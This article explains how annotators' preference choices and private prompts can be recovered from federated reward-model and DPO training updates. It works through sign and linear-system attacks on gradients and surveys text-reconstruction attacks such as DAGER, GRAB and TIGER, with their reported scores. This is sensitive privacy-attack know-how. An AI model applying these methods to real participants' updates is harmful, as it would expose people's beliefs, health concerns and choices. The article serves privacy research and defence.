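# Can annotators' preference judgments be recovered from reward model training updates?

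## Preference data, reward models and decentralised training

Companies that build chatbots tune them on human preferences. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training on many such picks shifts the model towards the kind of answer people favour. The company usually keeps the picks on its own machines. In decentralised training, they stay on each person's phone or laptop, which trains a copy of the model on them and sends back only the change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The question is whether someone who obtains that change, or the finished model, can recover the picks from it.

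*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) paraphrases a record of the kind found in a dataset of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Someone writes that they have been struggling with sleep. One answer suggests regular hours, less caffeine and seeing a doctor if the trouble lasts. The other recommends a prescription sedative, claiming that it works for everyone. If a person chose between these answers on a phone, their tap would stay on the phone, but that night the phone would compute an update and send it off. Choosing the first answer would reveal little about the person, while choosing the second might suggest that they already take sedatives, would like to, or simply dislike advice about caffeine.

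Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, warn that choices on politically charged or ethically sensitive prompts may expose a person's stance, beliefs or group membership, and so invite harassment or discrimination at work. Such risks are the usual argument for leaving the data where they are. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adds the legal argument that pooling such records on a central server conflicts with European data protection law.

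### Comparisons and reward models

A single training record, here called a comparison, consists of a prompt, two candidate responses, and the annotator's choice between them. The annotator may be a paid rater or an ordinary user whose app has shown two answers side by side. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes both ways of collecting comparisons, as well as the rating scales some projects use, which have as many as eight grades from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training usually discards the grade and keeps only which response was preferred, which leaves one bit of the annotator's judgement per comparison.

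A binary preference label records which of two responses an annotator preferred. The preferred response may still be false or poor. Anyone who recovers the label therefore learns only this comparison, and has to infer anything else.

A reward model turns these bits into scores. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number, r. They then assume that scores and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the usual form:

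P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences.

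Training then looks for weights that make the recorded choices probable. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the model scores the two responses equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen response two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points lower. With the texts and the model fixed, the annotator's choice affects this formula only by determining which response counts as "chosen". Training then moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight.

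Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on the same comparisons. In place of r it uses a score computed from two sets of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y after prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy from before preference training. The constant β controls how closely the trained model stays to that copy. A response scores high if training has made it more likely than it was before. The full derivation includes another term that depends only on the prompt, but it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. The resulting difference goes into the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. The practical difference for privacy is that under DPO the device sends an update to the language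 model that people will later talk to, rather than to a scoring model that the company may never release, as in the older method.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the participants and broadcasts the current weights w to them. Each participant's device divides its own comparisons into small batches, computes the gradient of the loss on a batch, takes a step, and moves on to the next batch, perhaps going through its data several times. It ends with its own version of the weights, w_k, and uploads that. The server then forms a weighted average,

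w_new = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

in which n_k is the number of comparisons participant k holds and n is the total over everyone in the average. Three people with 10, 30 and 60 comparisons would count for 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The server broadcasts the result to a fresh selection of participants, and the next round begins.

In the simplest version, a device treats all its data as one batch and takes a single step. Uploading the new weights is then equivalent to uploading the gradient, because the server can subtract the new weights from the ones it sent out and divide by the step size. With several local steps, the upload gives the sum of several gradients, each computed at slightly different weights, and separating them is harder. "Update" here refers to both cases.

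McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. That is a real reduction for a phone full of text messages, but little reassurance for preference data, because the secret may be one bit and the update holds a number for every trained weight, which can mean billions for a large model. McMahan and colleagues add that the strength of the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. A later survey of the field, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), says outright that the basic scheme comes with no formal guarantee of privacy.

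### What an attacker might want

An attacker might want to recover the text. In the sleep case, the prompt alone reveals a health complaint, whichever response the person tapped. Reconstructing training data from the gradient computed on it is called gradient inversion.

Or the attacker already has the text and wants the choice: sedative or sleep hygiene.

A third possible target is whether someone took part at all. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, and it can also be applied to a person. Revealing that someone took part is harmless if the participants are all the users of a popular app, but less so if a clinic recruited them from among its patients.

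The text and the annotator's choice can be exposed separately. Scrambling the choice does not protect a user whose prompt is sensitive, and an attacker who cannot reconstruct any of the text may still infer the choice if they have the text from another source.

The text often did come from elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a summarization dataset that OpenAI used. The prompts are public Reddit posts, a language model wrote the candidate summaries, and annotators marked the one they preferred. A server that hands out such tasks has the prompt and both responses before training starts, and lacks only the bit that records the annotator's choice. The situation is much the same for a chatbot that runs in a company's data centre, because the company's machines received the prompt and produced both answers, although in that case the prompt was originally private.

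*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where the language model runs on the phone itself. Participants build comparisons from their own daily queries, and the server's operator cannot see what they typed. An attacker in this setting would have to guess or reconstruct the text before inferring which response a participant preferred. Jiang and colleagues' method protects only the choice, and they accept that this is not enough when prompts or responses are sensitive.

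How much of the sleep comparison needs to be hidden depends on where the question came from. If a company sent it to a thousand paid raters, only each rater's choice needs to be hidden, but if someone typed it into a model on their own phone, the whole comparison does, including the question.

### Where the attacker stands

What an attacker can attempt also depends on what reaches them.

The best-placed attacker runs the server and receives each participant's update separately. This attacker also knows the exact weights each participant started from, because the server broadcast them. Security researchers distinguish an honest-but-curious operator, who follows the protocol and studies the updates received, from a malicious one, who may also tamper with the training.

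A server does not need the separate updates, however, because averaging uses only their sum. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server this sum and nothing else. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) proposes a scheme in which every pair of participants agrees on a random mask. One adds it to their update and the other subtracts it, so each upload on its own looks like random numbers, but the masks cancel in the total. Further steps let the server recover the sum when up to a third of the participants drop out partway through. The operator still learns whatever can be worked out from the sum. That may be little about any one participant when there are thousands, but if there are only two and one works for the operator, the operator can subtract that participant's update from the sum to get the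 other's exactly.

An outsider has only the finished model. If the company has published the weights or installed them on users' devices, the outsider can inspect every weight; otherwise they can only send inputs and look at the outputs. In both cases they see the combined effect of all training rounds, not the individual updates.

Other participants fall somewhere in between. A participant who receives the broadcast weights in two consecutive rounds can subtract one set from the other to get the average of everyone's updates in the first of those rounds. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it is designed to deliver that average.

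### Differential privacy and its units

Differential privacy (DP) is the standard way to state a limit on all such inferences at once. It applies to a randomised procedure M, for instance a training run with random noise in it, and to pairs of neighbouring datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

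P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much the output can depend on the data, and larger values let it depend more. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, reports the usual advice to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. If ε and δ are both zero, the output does not depend on the data. Nothing an attacker does with the output can weaken the guarantee.

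Jiang and colleagues show that when the protected unit is a single choice and δ is zero, an attacker's odds on which response a person preferred can change by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50% confidence can reach at most 73% if ε is 1, and 99.3% if ε is 5. The second limit permits near-certainty, but it does not mean that any actual attack reaches it.

A differential privacy (DP) guarantee depends on what counts as one unit, and preference data has three candidates. The smallest is the choice, where neighbouring datasets contain the same prompts and responses but differ in one flipped label. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) calls this label DP and describes it as a relaxation of ordinary DP. It suits the Reddit summaries, where the text is already public. The next unit is the whole comparison, including the text. This corresponds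 to what NIST, the US standards agency, calls *event-level privacy*, where neighbouring databases differ in one event or row. The largest unit is the person, with everything they contributed, and protection at this level is usually called user-level DP. There are also intermediate versions. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), for example, protects all of one person's choices together but treats the prompts and responses as public.

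An ε means little unless one knows whether it protects a single example or everything a person contributed. *How to DP-fy ML* describes a case in which each person contributes up to 20 examples and training protects single examples at ε = 2. Under the general conversion rule, the guarantee for each person is only ε = 40, which is very weak. The definition of DP also matters, though less. Some definitions compare datasets in which one record has been added or removed, and others compare datasets in which one has been replaced. At the same ε, the replacement version is roughly twice as strong.

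Which attackers a differential privacy (DP) guarantee covers depends on where the noise is added. If the server adds it after collecting the updates, the guarantee covers outsiders but not the server's operator. Under local DP, each participant randomises their contribution before sending it, so the guarantee covers the operator too. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines local DP for preference labels, with each label randomised before the learner receives it. A third option uses secure aggregation, in which each device adds too little noise to hide its own update, but the server receives only the sum, which contains enough noise to protect everyone as long as the cryptography holds.

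## How a single choice shows in a gradient

Suppose a phone trains a reward model on one comparison, the question about sleep, and uploads the gradient. The server's operator knows the prompt, both answers and the weights the phone started from, and wants to find out which answer the person chose. The sleep-hygiene answer is A and the sedative answer is B, an order fixed before anyone chose. The person's choice is z, which is 1 if they chose A and 0 if they chose B.

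### One comparison

Write d for A's lead over B, r(A) − r(B). The Bradley-Terry loss is then

loss = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

One of the two terms always vanishes. If the person chose A, the first remains, and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − 1. If they chose B, the second remains, and its slope is σ(d). Both cases fit into the single expression σ(d) − z. The chain rule multiplies this by the gradient of d with respect to the weights, which gives

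gradient = (σ(d) − z) · v, where v = ∇r(A) − ∇r(B)

The vector v has one entry for each weight, which measures how much a small increase in that weight would raise A's score relative to B's. It depends on the two texts and the current model. The person's choice affects only the coefficient of v. Since σ(d) lies strictly between 0 and 1, this coefficient is negative if they chose A and positive if they chose B.

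| A's lead, d | Coefficient if A chosen | Coefficient if B chosen |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.88 |

The operator can therefore compute v and take its dot product with the uploaded gradient. The result is the coefficient times the squared length of v, so its sign shows the person's choice. A single weight can also be enough to recover the choice. For example, if v is positive at that weight and the gradient is negative, the person chose A.

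In each row of the table, the two possible coefficients differ by exactly 1. The operator can use this as a check, because a gradient from this comparison must be v times one of two known numbers. The table also shows that the gradient is longer when the annotator makes the choice to which the model assigned the lower probability.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the same gradient in the usual notation, which puts the chosen response first. The coefficient is then always negative, and only the order of the two responses shows the choice. The paper is about training quality and does not discuss privacy. If the order is fixed in advance, the algebra above is enough to read the choice from the coefficient's sign.

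Their paper also shows the form of v for a standard reward model. The score is r = w · h + b, where h is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, and w and b belong to the small layer added on top. For the weights w, v is h(A) − h(B), the difference between the two representations. The constant b adds the same amount to both scores, so its gradient is always zero. If training leaves the language model frozen, v stays the same in every round. If the language model is trained too, v has further entries for its weights, and the operator has to recompute them as the model changes.

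Attacks on classifiers have long read labels from the signs of gradients. *iDLG* (2020) presents this method as a fix for an earlier attack, which guessed inputs and labels together and often got the labels wrong. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class, and the true class's row has a gradient of the opposite sign from the others. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) applies a similar sign rule to language models that sort text into two classes. With several classes, an attacker can compare the rows without knowing the input, but a reward model has only one row, so the attacker needs v to tell which answer each sign indicates.

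### The preference axis in DPO

The DPO score compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, which contributes nothing to the gradient, so

v = β [∇ log π(A | x) − ∇ log π(B | x)]

Jiang and colleagues call the line along this vector the preference axis. They prove that, with the prompt, the responses and the model fixed, flipping the choice changes the gradient by exactly v. Even in a model with billions of weights, the choice therefore affects only one number, the gradient's component along this axis. The proof uses only the form of the loss, so it holds for any network. Jiang and colleagues build their privacy mechanism on this result. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) give the same gradient in *InfoPO* to explain why DPO training often makes even the preferred responses less likely.

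An attacker who lacks the reference model can still tell which response the annotator chose, because the reference model affects only the size of the coefficient in the formula. At the first step of DPO, the trained model is identical to the reference, so every d is 0 and every coefficient is −0.5 or 0.5. The attacker therefore doesn't need to compute the scores for that step.

Jiang and colleagues warn that their analysis of DPO does not carry over directly to other preference losses. The loss that Xiao and colleagues propose is a useful test of how much this matters. Let a and b be the gradients of the log-probabilities of responses A and B, and let ρ be the ratio π / π_ref of a response. The gradient of their loss is −a + ρ(B) b if the person chose A, and ρ(A) a − b if the person chose B. Flipping the choice moves the gradient along a − b, as it does in DPO, only if the two ratios are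 equal. But as long as a and b point in different directions, an attacker who knows both can still see which one has the negative coefficient, and therefore which response the person chose. The leak thus does not depend on the exact geometry that Jiang and colleagues prove for DPO.

### Several comparisons at once

Phones rarely send the gradient of one comparison. If a phone takes a single step on a batch of n comparisons, the server receives

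G = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ, with cᵢ = σ(dᵢ) − zᵢ

or this sum divided by n. Averaging over many phones gives a longer sum of the same kind. After several local steps the equation holds only approximately, because the vectors shift as the phone's weights change.

An operator who knows all the texts knows every vector v, so only the n coefficients are unknown. Each weight in the model gives one linear equation in these coefficients. The solution is unique if the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no vector is a sum of multiples of the others. If two different solutions gave the same G, subtracting one from the other would let us write one of the vectors as such a sum. When the solution is unique, the operator can solve the system and read each choice from the sign of its coefficient.

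A large model has far more equations than the operator needs. Jiang and colleagues put the gradient of one comparison at more than 100 GB for a model with over 30 billion weights, so keeping a full v for each comparison takes a lot of storage. The operator can instead use a subset of the weights, such as one layer, provided that the vectors are still independent when restricted to those entries.

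*Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for classifiers. Two organisations, such as a bank and an online shop, hold different facts about the same customers, and only one has the labels. The other receives only gradients averaged over a batch. Because it knows its own part of the calculation, it can write these gradients as a known matrix multiplied by unknown coefficients. It can recover every label if the batch is no larger than the rank of that matrix, which is the number of independent rows in it. For comparisons, the equivalent condition is that the vectors v are independent.

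With a frozen language model, fitting a reward head is logistic regression on the differences h(A) − h(B). In *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012) consider an attacker who knows everything in a database except one secret bit per person, such as whether they have a disease. They point out that any published sum over the records can be written as a linear function of these bits. Each record contributes one known value if its bit is 0 and another if its bit is 1, so its contribution is the first value plus the bit times the difference between the two values. The same rewriting works for any preference loss whose gradient is a sum over comparisons, including the one Xiao and colleagues use.

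### A worked example

Take a reward head with three weights, all of them still at zero. Every response scores 0, every d is 0, and each coefficient is −0.5 for a choice of A or 0.5 for a choice of B. The batch holds three comparisons, with these differences in representation:

v₁ = (1, 0, 2), v₂ = (0, 1, −1), v₃ = (1, 1, 0)

The annotator chooses A, then B, then A. The phone computes

G = −0.5 · (1, 0, 2) + 0.5 · (0, 1, −1) − 0.5 · (1, 1, 0) = (−1, 0, −1.5)

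and uploads those three numbers. The server writes down one equation for each weight:

c₁ + c₃ = −1, c₂ + c₃ = 0, 2c₁ − c₂ = −1.5

The first two equations give c₁ = −1 − c₃ and c₂ = −c₃. Substituting these into the third gives −2 − c₃ = −1.5, so c₃ = −0.5, c₁ = −0.5 and c₂ = 0.5. The signs of c₁, c₂ and c₃ are negative, positive and negative, so the choices were A, B and A.

There is another way to get the answer. Three choices allow only eight patterns, and the server can compute the sum for each:

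| Choices | Sum | Opposite choices | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | (−1, −1, −0.5) | B, B, B | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| A, A, B | (0, 0, −0.5) | B, B, A | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| A, B, A | (−1, 0, −1.5) | B, A, B | (1, 0, 1.5) |
| A, B, B | (0, 1, −1.5) | B, A, A | (0, −1, 1.5) |

No two patterns give the same sum, so the upload identifies the pattern. Unlike plain equation-solving, this kind of search uses the fact that each coefficient can take only two values, but the number of patterns doubles with every comparison. *RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2023) attacks recommender systems without trying every pattern. It uses numerical optimisation to look for the clicks or ratings whose simulated update is closest to the one received.

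### Where recovery breaks down

**When two people judge the same pair,** their comparisons have the same v, so their combined contribution is (2σ(d) − z₁ − z₂) · v. At d = 0 the combined coefficient is −1 if both chose A, 1 if both chose B, and 0 if they disagreed. A server that sees only this sum can work out how many of them chose A, which reveals both choices if they agreed but not who chose what if they disagreed. If it learns that 990 of a thousand raters chose A, it can be 99% confident that any given rater did. If each rater's update arrives separately, the server can read each sign as before.

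**There are more comparisons than trainable weights.** The vectors must be linearly dependent, so the linear system has many solutions. This case is more likely if participants train only a small part of the model. Suppose the three-weight example gains a fourth comparison with v₄ = (0, 0, 1). Because v₁ + v₂ equals v₃ + v₄, the choices A, A, B, B and B, B, A, A both give a sum of zero, and the server cannot distinguish them. Each of the other fourteen patterns still gives a unique sum.

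The gradient of a single weight can reveal several choices. If three comparisons have v equal to 1, 2 and 4 and all scores are equal, the eight possible patterns of choices give eight different totals, from −3.5 to 3.5. Twenty comparisons would need more than a million distinguishable totals, so in practice numerical precision and the computation the search requires limit how many choices can be recovered. Liu and colleagues likewise note that a classifier's labels may be recoverable from batches too large for a unique solution, because the attacker needs only the signs and several solutions may have the same signs. They recovered over 90% of the labels in some experiments with large batches by training an attack model to match the observed gradients.

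**The vectors are nearly parallel.** Take v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 0.004), with d = 0 for both. If the first person chooses A and the second chooses B, the result is (0, 0.002). If they choose the other way round, it is (0, −0.002). A phone that rounds its upload to two decimal places sends (0, 0) either way. Although the vectors are linearly independent, the server can recover only the tally after rounding, as if both people had judged the same pair.

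It is not yet clear how common this is on real preference data. Jiang and colleagues took 32 gradient samples from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion weights, on Anthropic's dialogue data. Ten directions accounted for 62.5% of the gradients' total squared length, and twenty for 89.2%. If the 32 gradients had been equally long and at right angles to one another, the shares would have been 31% and 62.5%. The gradients therefore overlap a good deal, but the remaining twelve directions still hold 10.8%. Recovery depends on the weakest direction, and these figures do not show how weak it is.

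**The upload contains rounding errors or noise.** Suppose errors of 0.15, −0.15 and −0.15 are added to the worked example, so that the server receives (−0.85, −0.15, −1.65). Solving the equations gives coefficients of −0.95, −0.25 and 0.10, which read as A, A, B, so two of the three choices are wrong. The nearest sum in the table is still that of the correct choices, A, B, A, at a distance of 0.26, and every other sum is more than 1.4 away. Searching the table gives the right answer whenever the error vector is shorter than 0.5, half the distance between the two closest sums.

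The attacker can also use the two responses' scores to make the linear method more robust to noise. If A leads by two points, the coefficient is either −0.12 or 0.88. If the attacker compares the estimate with zero, an upward error of just over 0.12 is enough to make them misread the first value. Comparing it with the midpoint, 0.38, allows an error of up to 0.5 in either direction. Without noise, the sign alone reveals the choice, so the attacker doesn't need the scores.

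Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove a general limit on how many secret bits an attacker can get wrong because of errors in the equations. Suppose m linear equations determine a smaller number of secret bits, and the error in each equation is at most e. If the attacker solves for the bits by least squares and rounds each result to 0 or 1, at most 4me² / s² bits are wrong, where s is the least singular value of the equations' coefficient matrix. This value is the shortest length that a combination of the matrix's columns can have when the weights form a vector of length 1, and it approaches zero as the columns become linearly dependent.

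The bound favors an attacker when the vectors are well spread. If 10,000 comparisons have vectors at right angles to each other, with entries of 1 and −1, then s² equals m and the limit is 4e² wrong bits. Flipping one choice changes each entry of the sum by only 1, yet an error of 10 in every entry still leaves at most 400 choices wrong, or 4%, while guessing would get about half wrong. The attacker can tolerate this much error because each choice appears in so many equations. Real gradients overlap more than this, which makes s smaller and the guarantee weaker.

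Noise also hides some choices better than others. Xie and colleagues show that, for the weights of the reward head, the gradient's length is the size of the coefficient times the distance between the two representations. Among pairs with nearly equal coefficients, the gradients they measured grew with this distance. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the shortest gradients on average. Such a pair may be two programs that are identical except for one mistake. Safety pairs, in which one response may refuse a harmful request and the other comply, were much further apart. With the same amount of noise, a choice about whether a chatbot should refuse will tend to be easier to recover than one about a bug. This is an inference from the gradient lengths, since Xie and colleagues did not test any attacks.

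The proposed improvement to training would reduce the difference in gradient size between pairs. It multiplies each pair's loss by a positive weight, which is larger for pairs with similar representations. This leaves the signs of the gradients unchanged and makes the choices with the weakest signal easier to detect against a fixed level of noise.

If the attacker doesn't know the text, and so doesn't know v, the signs in a reward head's gradient don't reveal which response the annotator chose. But an attacker with a list of possible comparisons, such as a company that knows its pool of rating tasks but not which one a phone used, can compute v for each task and check whether the gradient is v multiplied by one of the two allowed coefficients. With thousands of weights, a wrong task is very unlikely to match by chance.

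*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a comparable test on classifiers. After reconstructing an input, the attack tries every possible label and keeps the one whose gradient best matches the observed gradient. It uses only neurons that respond to that input and no other in the batch, so other inputs with the same label do not interfere.

If there is no such list, the attacker may not know how many comparisons the phone used. Bouros and Liavas (2026) explain in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the rank of a layer's gradient normally equals the number of inputs in the batch, as long as the layer is large enough and nobody has added noise. A reward model's final layer cannot reveal the number of comparisons this way, because its gradient is a single row and has a rank of at most 1. Deeper layers have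 larger gradient matrices, but a language model applies them separately to each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their rank therefore reflects the number of tokens and does not directly give the number of comparisons.

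## Recovering private prompts and responses from gradients

If someone asks about sleep on a phone that runs its own language model, the server's operator doesn't see the question or the two answers, and has to reconstruct them from the update before working out which answer the person chose. Researchers have recovered text from the gradients of language models that classify sentences or predict the next token, and reward models share most of their structure with these models.

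### Gradient matching

In the oldest method, the attacker starts with a batch of random data, computes the gradient it would produce, and measures how far that gradient is from the one the phone sent. The attacker then changes the data slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats this thousands of times. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) and used it to recover images and part of the training text of BERT, an early language model. *iDLG* later tried to fix this attack.

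This method suits images because a pixel's brightness can change in small steps. Since words cannot change this way, an attacker recovering text adjusts embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens, then replaces each one with the nearest real token. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* that this tends to find the right words in the wrong order, because a token's identity affects its embedding far more than its position does. TAG (2021) refined the distance measure. LAMP (2022) alternated the small adjustments with random reordering and used a second language model to favour fluent sentences.

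Word order remained a problem. In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) show LAMP reconstructing "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night" as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". They score reconstructions from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words, and ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. When LAMP reconstructed one-sentence film reviews from the gradients of the language model GPT-2, its ROUGE-1 was 31.4 for a single sentence and 6.8 for a batch of eight.

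### Testing tokens against the gradient

DAGER, the attack that Petrov and colleagues propose, does not guess the whole batch at once. It checks each token in the vocabulary separately.

All these models are transformers, which pass one vector per token through a stack of blocks. The length of these vectors, d, is the layer width. In each block, a linear layer multiplies every token's vector by the same matrix of weights, W. If the b token vectors in the batch form the rows of a matrix X, the layer's output is Q = XW, and the chain rule gives

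gradient of W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

where L is the loss. Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors. The attacker does not know the weights in the sum, but does not need them.

Suppose the width is 3 and the message has two tokens, "sleep" with the vector (1, 0, 1) and "pills" with the vector (0, 1, 1). The phone might send a gradient with these columns:

(0.2, 0.5, 0.7), (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5)

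In every column the third number is the sum of the first two, because this holds for both token vectors. The server can now check each word in the vocabulary for this pattern. "Sleep" and "pills" fit it, but "taxes", with the vector (1, 1, 1), does not. If the message had contained a third token whose vector did not fit this pattern, the columns could have pointed in any direction and the server could not have ruled out any word.

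Petrov and colleagues prove more generally that if the batch has fewer tokens than the layer's width and ∂L/∂Q has full rank, the gradient's columns span the same space as the token vectors. A random vector has probability zero of lying in that space. Rounding errors push even the correct tokens slightly outside it, so the attack accepts any candidate whose distance from the space is below a threshold (0.00001 in the first block).

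The first test gives the attacker a set of tokens but doesn't show how they form sentences. GPT-2 adds a token's position to its embedding, so the test also reveals the position. Llama models apply positions later, so the test gives only an unordered set.

The attack uses the second block's gradient to assemble sentences. In a GPT-style model (a decoder), each position can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so the vector that enters the second block at position 3 depends only on the first three tokens. The attacker takes a token that could start a sentence, appends each candidate token in turn, runs the short sequence through the first block, and tests the result against the second block's gradient. The attacker keeps the sequences that pass and extends them by another token, repeating this until no extension passes.

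For a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first test cut GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones.

BERT is an encoder, in which every position draws on the whole sentence, so the attacker cannot test the beginning of a sentence without knowing its end. The attacker has to try up to ten million complete combinations. ROUGE-1 on the film reviews fell from 100 for one sentence to 37.1 for eight.

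The attack's results on decoders were close to perfect. On Llama 2, with seven billion weights and a width of 4,096, it achieved ROUGE-1 scores between 98.2 and 99.7 for batches of 128 sentences from three datasets, but each batch took more than two hours of computation. On GPT-2, with a width of 768, it scored 98.0 for a batch of 32 film reviews but only 2.8 for 64, because the larger batch had too many tokens for that width. It also recovered a single legal text of 512 tokens from GPT-2 without error.

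The attack is harder when phones take several training steps before uploading. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues argue in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* that classic gradient inversion then becomes much less applicable, because the server sees only the total change in the weights. This seriously hinders gradient matching but affects the span test less. The vectors entering the first block stay the same while the weights above them change, so the sum of several gradients lies in the same space as each of them. With 16 reviews and ten passes through the data, Petrov and colleagues still reached a ROUGE-1 of 95.4 on GPT-2. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the score to 84.2.

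### Dropout, rounding and noise

Dropout, a common guard against overfitting, adds randomness to real training by switching off a random part of the network at each step, and the attacker does not know which part. Feng and colleagues start from this problem. They also freeze the embedding table, because its gradient is nonzero only in the rows for tokens that occurred in the text, which can reveal those tokens without a search.

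Feng and colleagues' attack, GRAB, is a form of gradient matching. It guesses the dropout pattern along with the text, then reorders the recovered words by a systematic search. On BERT with dropout, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 87.7 for single sentences, against 76.9 without guessing the dropout pattern. On the large version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, it scored 74.1 with the guess and 7.1 without it. Larger batches weakened the attack but didn't stop it, and it scored 54.9 for 32 sentences and 39.7 for 128. They also tried raising the dropout rate, but the classifier became useless before the attack failed.

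*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in DAGER, its yes-or-no test for tokens. A small error in the gradient can push a correct token past the test's threshold, and DAGER then fails to recover the sentence. TIGER starts from 500 random vectors for each position and moves each one, in up to 3,000 steps, towards the spaces given by the gradients of the first 15 blocks, so it doesn't need a clear result from any single block. It keeps the vector that ends up closest to those spaces and picks the token nearest to it.

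Kalikman and colleagues added random noise with standard deviation σ to every gradient entry of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with four billion weights. These are TIGER's ROUGE-1 scores for sequences of 16 tokens:

| Noise σ | 1 sequence | 2 sequences | 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 49.6 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 19.4 |

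The middle column is the closest to a preference comparison, which consists of two sequences. Even the strongest noise in the table is mild, because in a separate test the model's accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01. On EmbeddingGemma, a small encoder, noise of 0.00001 cut the score for one sequence from 90.8 to 48.1.

In these experiments, DAGER scored 0 at every nonzero noise level and also when the gradients were in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With BF16 gradients, TIGER fell only from 99.1 to 94.5 on Gemma and from 72.2 to 65.5 on the encoder. The zeros overstate DAGER's weakness. Petrov and colleagues had scored above 99 with it on 16-bit Llama models, and a version that averages the distance over several blocks reached 74.0 on GPT-2 at σ = 0.00001 and 20.7 at σ = 0.0001. The outcome seems to depend a good deal on how the attacker sets up the test.

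None of these noise levels provides a useful privacy guarantee. Feng and colleagues computed an ε of more than two million for noise that reduced their classifier's quality score from 0.77 to 0.25. Kalikman and colleagues did not compute a guarantee.

### How many comparisons fit

DAGER's limit applies to the total number of tokens in a batch. Preference data reaches this limit quickly because the model processes each comparison as two sequences, each with the prompt followed by one response. A comparison with a 100-token prompt and two 400-token responses therefore uses 1,000 tokens.

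| Model | Layer width | Comparisons below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 8 |

This count is slightly too strict because, in a decoder without dropout, the prompt produces the same vectors in both sequences and should be counted only once. Each comparison then needs 900 dimensions, so a ninth comparison fits into the largest model. But two answers of 2,100 tokens each would exceed the width of the 8B model on their own. The limit protects long answers and large batches, and it is higher in wider models.

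*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026), a later attack, builds a pool of likely tokens, generates many candidate texts from it, and selects the few whose gradients add up to the observed one. Li and Li tested it on GPT-J, which has a width of 4,096, with film reviews of up to 512 tokens. For 16 reviews at a time, SOMP scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L and DAGER scored 31.6. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

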